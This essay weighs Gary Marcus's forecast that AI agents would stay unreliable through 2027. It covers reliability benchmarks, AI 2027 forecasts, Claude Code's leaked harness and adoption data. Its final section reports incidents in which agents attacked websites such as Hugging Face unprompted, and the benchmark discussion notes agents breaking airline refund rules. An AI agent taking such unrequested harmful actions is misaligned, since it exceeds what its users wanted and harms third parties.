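But the 80% horizon grew fast. AI Futures Project calculated that it was lengthening at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from its April 2025 model, in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. The pace was only 0.66 times that of the graph the group originally published, which contained an error. This growth is good evidence against the idea that agents were improving only when measured at a 50% success rate. But 80% is far below what most people would call reliable, and the horizon doesn't measure how much damage failures do or whether the agent notices them.

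### Repeating a success

Rabanser and colleagues measured these other aspects of reliability directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

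The researchers ran every task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. This gave them twelve metrics: four for consistency, three for robustness, three for predictability, and two for safety.

The most important for Marcus's prediction is outcome consistency, which is high if repeated runs of a task end the same way. Let p be the share of runs of a task that succeed. The variance of the result is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

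1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

| Share of runs that succeed | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |
| 0% or 100% | 1 |

An agent's score is its average over all tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds every time on the same 70% of tasks and fails every time on the rest, while another has a 70% chance of succeeding at any task. Both succeed 70% of the time, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.16. A user could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second might fail at any of them. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score is only informative alongside the success rate.

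Running each task only five times makes agents look more consistent than they are. If runs are independent, a task with a true success rate of 70% will score about 0.33 on average after five runs, rather than 0.16, because all five runs will sometimes succeed by luck.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents that could do a task often failed when given it again. They tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computation they used varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem.

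This seems to conflict with the METR data that Zhao cites, in which all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. METR's tasks range from very short to very long, so most may be either easy or far too hard for a given agent, which would make its results look consistent. The tasks in the two benchmarks may more often have been near the limit of what the models could do.

The results for robustness were better. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats but, oddly, some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded, particularly on GAIA. Agents with this weakness are hard to release to the public.

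On predictability, newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely, and Claude models did best. But for someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer, it matters more whether an agent is less confident when it is wrong. This improved on τ-bench, but most models' confidence was still no better than chance for choosing which results to accept, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA it did not noticeably improve, and some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Marcus's complaint that it would be hard to know in advance what an agent would do therefore holds up well here.

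Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe, and averaged the other three dimensions. By this measure, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while success rates rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA. The improvement was small partly because most models already had nearly perfect results with broken tools and changed formats, so those components of the score could hardly rise further. Rabanser and colleagues also chose equal weights, and someone who cared mainly about knowing when to trust an agent would choose different ones.

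The study had other limits. It used one harness for each benchmark and did not include Claude Code or Codex, so it provides little evidence about programming, where agents were strongest. An LLM judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. Where the models allowed it, Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in how an LLM chooses its words, so agents in everyday use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

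Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because current agents are far from perfect. They accept that a perfect agent would not need it, since an agent that never fails is automatically consistent and can always be confident. They are clearly right about 2025, when the best agents scored between 30% and 46% on the tests of office and spreadsheet work.

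## How the prediction was judged

When Marcus published his predictions for 2026, he also graded his predictions for 2025. By his count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions were correct, including the one about agents. He wrote that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable".

Four of the 17 predictions overlap so much that they are nearly one. Marcus had said that generative AI would remain unreliable, keep hallucinating and keep making reasoning errors, and that agents would be unreliable. An agent whose LLM makes things up and reasons badly will not be reliable, so these four were likely to be right or wrong together. Counting them as one leaves 13 correct out of 14, which is almost the same percentage but three fewer correct predictions.

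### Inverting the prediction

Marcus marked all seven of his predictions for 2024 as correct. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and critiqued the list at Marcus's request, gave him about three and a quarter out of seven. Marcus thought this was very uncharitable. Habryka had inverted each prediction and asked whether the original or the inverse better described the year. This test is crude, but it suits predictions without numbers.

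The evidence fits Marcus's prediction much better than its opposite, which is that companies would not hype agents throughout 2025 or that agents would be close to reliable in a fairly wide range of uses. Companies promoted agents all year, the best model finished only 30% of the tasks in a simulated office, and agents often failed at tasks they had completed before.

His mid-January claim that 2025 would bring only demos does badly on the same test. The opposite claim is that companies would sell agents that people used for real work, and by September customers were paying for Claude Code at an annual rate of more than $500 million.

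Newport judged Altman's forecast, not Marcus's, but reached much the same conclusion. He wrote that nothing like Claude Code or Codex had appeared for other kinds of work, and that products such as ChatGPT agent were nowhere near ready to take over large parts of people's jobs. His verdict is not fully independent, since he interviewed Marcus for the article behind it. He also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who complained of "overpredictions" in the industry and preferred to speak of the "Decade of the Agent".

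Newport takes Karpathy to be implicitly agreeing with Marcus, but the two men agree about 2025 and not about the longer term. Marcus had told Newport that LLMs would never be able to deliver what the companies promised. Karpathy, in a remark about AGI that *2025 in AI predictions* quotes, called the remaining problems difficult but "tractable" and guessed that they would take about a decade to solve.

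*2025 in AI predictions*, which scores forecasts by many people, marked a related prediction by Marcus as correct. He had predicted that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage. It marked as false a claim that the agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Most of the forecasts it scored had overestimated AI, but it warns that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Marcus therefore looks good partly because he is being compared with them.

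### Does coding count against him?

The best case against Marcus's prediction starts with coding. One reader of Newport's essay called 2025 the year of coding agents, if not of agents in general. Another thought agents had gone from "barely useful to actually quite competent", and a developer who builds AI into software reported that almost everything about the job had changed. AI Futures Project graded as "fairly accurate" its own forecast that coding agents would make substantial changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or even days.

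Marcus could not convincingly reply that coding falls under his exception for "very narrow" uses. His August essay listed maintaining whole software systems among the big things agents were supposed to do. If all of programming is very narrow, then so are accounting and law, and the prediction covers hardly any jobs.

The reply still has some merit, because coding was a special case, even if a very large one. Newport notes that the industry expected agents' skill at coding to carry over to other multi-step work, and in 2025 it mostly did not.

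Coding agents weaken Marcus's prediction but don't overturn it, even without the exception, because he predicted that agents would be unreliable, not useless. The best agent still failed 19% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, and programmers generally reviewed what their agents wrote. Whether that is "far from" reliable is debatable. AI Futures Project thinks coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than it had expected.

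### How much being right proves

The prediction's success is weaker evidence for Marcus's theory because many people with other theories would have predicted the same thing. AI 2027, the scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027, a forecast very different from Marcus's outlook. Yet it also described the agents of 2025 as impressive in theory but "in practice unreliable", with social media full of stories about tasks they had bungled. AI Futures Project graded that description in early 2026 and called it "broadly accurate".

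In February 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, criticized Marcus for repeatedly declaring that LLMs could not do things that the next model then did. In the same post he granted that Marcus was right that agents were not yet working well, and added that if they were, the world would already look very strange.

The unreliability of agents in 2025 barely helps to decide between Marcus's view and that of AI 2027, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose someone thinks the two views equally likely, and that Marcus's implies a 95% chance of unreliable agents in 2025 and AI 2027's a 90% chance. Learning that agents were unreliable should raise this person's confidence in Marcus's view from 50% to about 51%, so the result is almost no evidence that LLMs are a dead end. It is good evidence that executives were overselling their products. Someone who believed Weil's "no question"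 might have given unreliable agents only a 30% chance, and against that view the same result raises confidence in Marcus's from 50% to 76%.

AI 2027 also made the more detailed forecast, because it said in advance which agents would catch on, while Marcus covered everything that worked with a vague exception. It predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order food and check with the user before buying, that these would struggle to find users, and that coding and research agents would begin to change those professions. AI Futures Project points out that the launch post for ChatGPT agent opened with an animation of the agent booking a trip on Expedia.

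But AI 2027 was too optimistic about speed. On the measures that AI Futures Project could quantify, progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and the group moved its forecasts later over the year. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Lifland's date is compatible with Marcus's "probably not this decade", although the two expect very different things to happen afterwards.

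### Claude Code as vindication

In spring 2026, after Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus became much more positive about that agent. He called it "the biggest advance in AI since the LLM" in an article of that title and said it proved him right. The leak had revealed a 3,167-line piece of conventional code, mostly if-then rules, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. Marcus took this to mean that Anthropic did not trust an LLM to get important patterns right and had turned to the neurosymbolic approach he had advocated for 25 years. He wrote that this approach, not scaling, had made Claude Code better. He added that Claude Code was not close to perfect and that its symbolic part was "a mess".

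One objection is that this code is a harness, which is ordinary software. A reader made a similar point under Marcus's post, noting that OpenAI had screened GPT-3's output for objectionable content with simple string matching. If rules around an LLM make a system neurosymbolic, then every agent is neurosymbolic, including Operator, ChatGPT agent and the Claude agent that lost money on metal cubes. Being neurosymbolic therefore cannot explain why Claude Code did better than they did.

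A very good harness might explain it. Harnesses certainly help, as when Anthropic's shop improved after the company made Claude check prices before quoting them. But Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark, and success rates still rose steadily from older models to newer ones, so those gains must have come from the models. The gains may not have come from scaling, since companies also changed how they trained their models, but they contradict the idea that conventional code was responsible for most of the improvement. Neither benchmark tested coding, so the balance between model and harness could be different for Claude Code.

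The post is also hard to reconcile with Marcus's remark to Newport a few months earlier that the companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools", because that description fits an LLM inside thousands of lines of tangled if-then rules fairly well.

Marcus's theory has become broader as a result. A reliable agent built mostly from an LLM would have counted against his earlier argument that LLMs alone would not produce reliable agents, but it would count as a success for his side if any harness makes a system neurosymbolic. A reliable neurosymbolic agent would still contradict his forecast that agents would not be reliable in 2025, 2026 or 2027, because he made no exception for neurosymbolic systems.

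### Agents at the end of 2026

Agents improved greatly in 2026. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, had forecast that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. By December, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz described AI capabilities as "advancing scary fast" in a November issue of his weekly newsletter, *AI #195* (2026).

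This is evidence against the view that LLMs had stopped improving. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because an agent that often finishes a long task may still fail badly at others. A user who gives an agent access to a calendar and a credit card needs to know how often it will do something stupid.

Results on ordinary work were less impressive. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported that agents completed only about one in four real-world work tasks in a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. The best agent in the simulated company had scored a similar 30% a year earlier, but this does not mean that agents had stopped improving, because the tasks were different and researchers usually make new benchmarks hard enough for current models to fail. The Berkeley result also predates the strongest models of the autumn. Still, agents in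 July were not doing this kind of work reliably, which is what Marcus had predicted for 2026.

Adoption outside coding was also low. In *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported figures from Uber for the week of Halloween. Agents had arranged 500 food deliveries and four rides out of 320 million trips and deliveries, or fewer than two in a million. Salesforce had wanted its customers to have a billion agents within a year, but it was struggling to win business for its Agentforce service. The research firm Gartner reviewed companies' agent deployments and found a "robust" return on investment in fewer than 10% of them.

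These numbers fit Marcus's forecast if it is about how widely agents would be used, but they are weak evidence about reliability. Ordering a ride takes only a few taps, so few people might use an agent for it even if the agent worked perfectly. Olson also gives a counterexample, Meta's agent Muse, which reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks.

Banks had a more direct reason to care about reliability. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that large US banks would let customers' agents look at accounts but not transfer money on their own. Fear of fraud and liability may explain this as well as fear of mistakes. Agents can't finish many of the errands that the companies advertised in 2025 if they can't make payments.

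### From unreliable to dangerous

In January 2025 Marcus had expected that agents would not work very well, but by autumn 2026 he thought they worked well enough to do serious damage. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), he discussed an Axios report of security incidents involving agents from OpenAI and other companies, and called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. As with the 2025 incidents, a failure rate can't be calculated from the count alone.

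On 9 October the New York Times reported on incidents involving Anthropic's agents. Marcus responded the next day in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026). He called the news fairly serious and likened the incidents to those at OpenAI, which he blamed for attacks on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. He wrote that current agents "simply cannot be trusted" and that companies should withdraw them until they can fix them, as a carmaker would recall a car with defective brakes.

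An agent that attacks a website unasked is unreliable, since reliability includes avoiding severe failures, so Marcus can fairly count these incidents in favour of his forecast. They fit his explanation less well. Compounding errors and a missing world model should make an agent lose track of what it is doing in a long task, but an agent that manages to attack a website has kept track of its goal and its surroundings quite well. It lacks a grasp of what its user would want, or a disposition to respect those wishes. Marcus had named the weak grasp of users' intentions as one reason among several in January 2025, and he had warned the US Senate about the security risks of agents in May 2023.

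His post of 22 October, *Breaking news* (2026), followed an Axios report that agents were causing trouble for US banks. He pointed out that criminals do not need the most advanced models to do harm, and predicted things would get worse. Two days later, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), he acknowledged that friends of his had "gotten a lot out of generative AI (mainly for coding)".

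He returned to reliability on 13 November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), an essay mostly about falling share prices. He wrote that studies showing poor returns on AI spending seemed to confirm his warnings about unreliable LLMs, and that the systems were still poor at following instructions. Poor returns can have other causes, such as high prices or companies that have not reorganised their work. He granted that "there is an argument that things are improving", and doubted only that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. This was a much milder claim than the one he made to Newport, that the technology would never deliver. He admitted one mistake, which was expecting the high valuations of AI companies to collapse much sooner.

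With a few weeks of 2026 left, his forecast seems to have held for two of the three years in which he ruled out reliable general agents. The third, 2027, may be harder. Mowshowitz wrote on 19 November that if trends continue, AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. *2025 in AI predictions* records a more modest test that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered in 2025. His median date for an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish was 2028. It would have to collect receipts from different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill out the form and send it to the tax authorities, all as well as a competent manager could in a week. Marcus ruled out agents like that for 2027 and called them unlikely in 2028.
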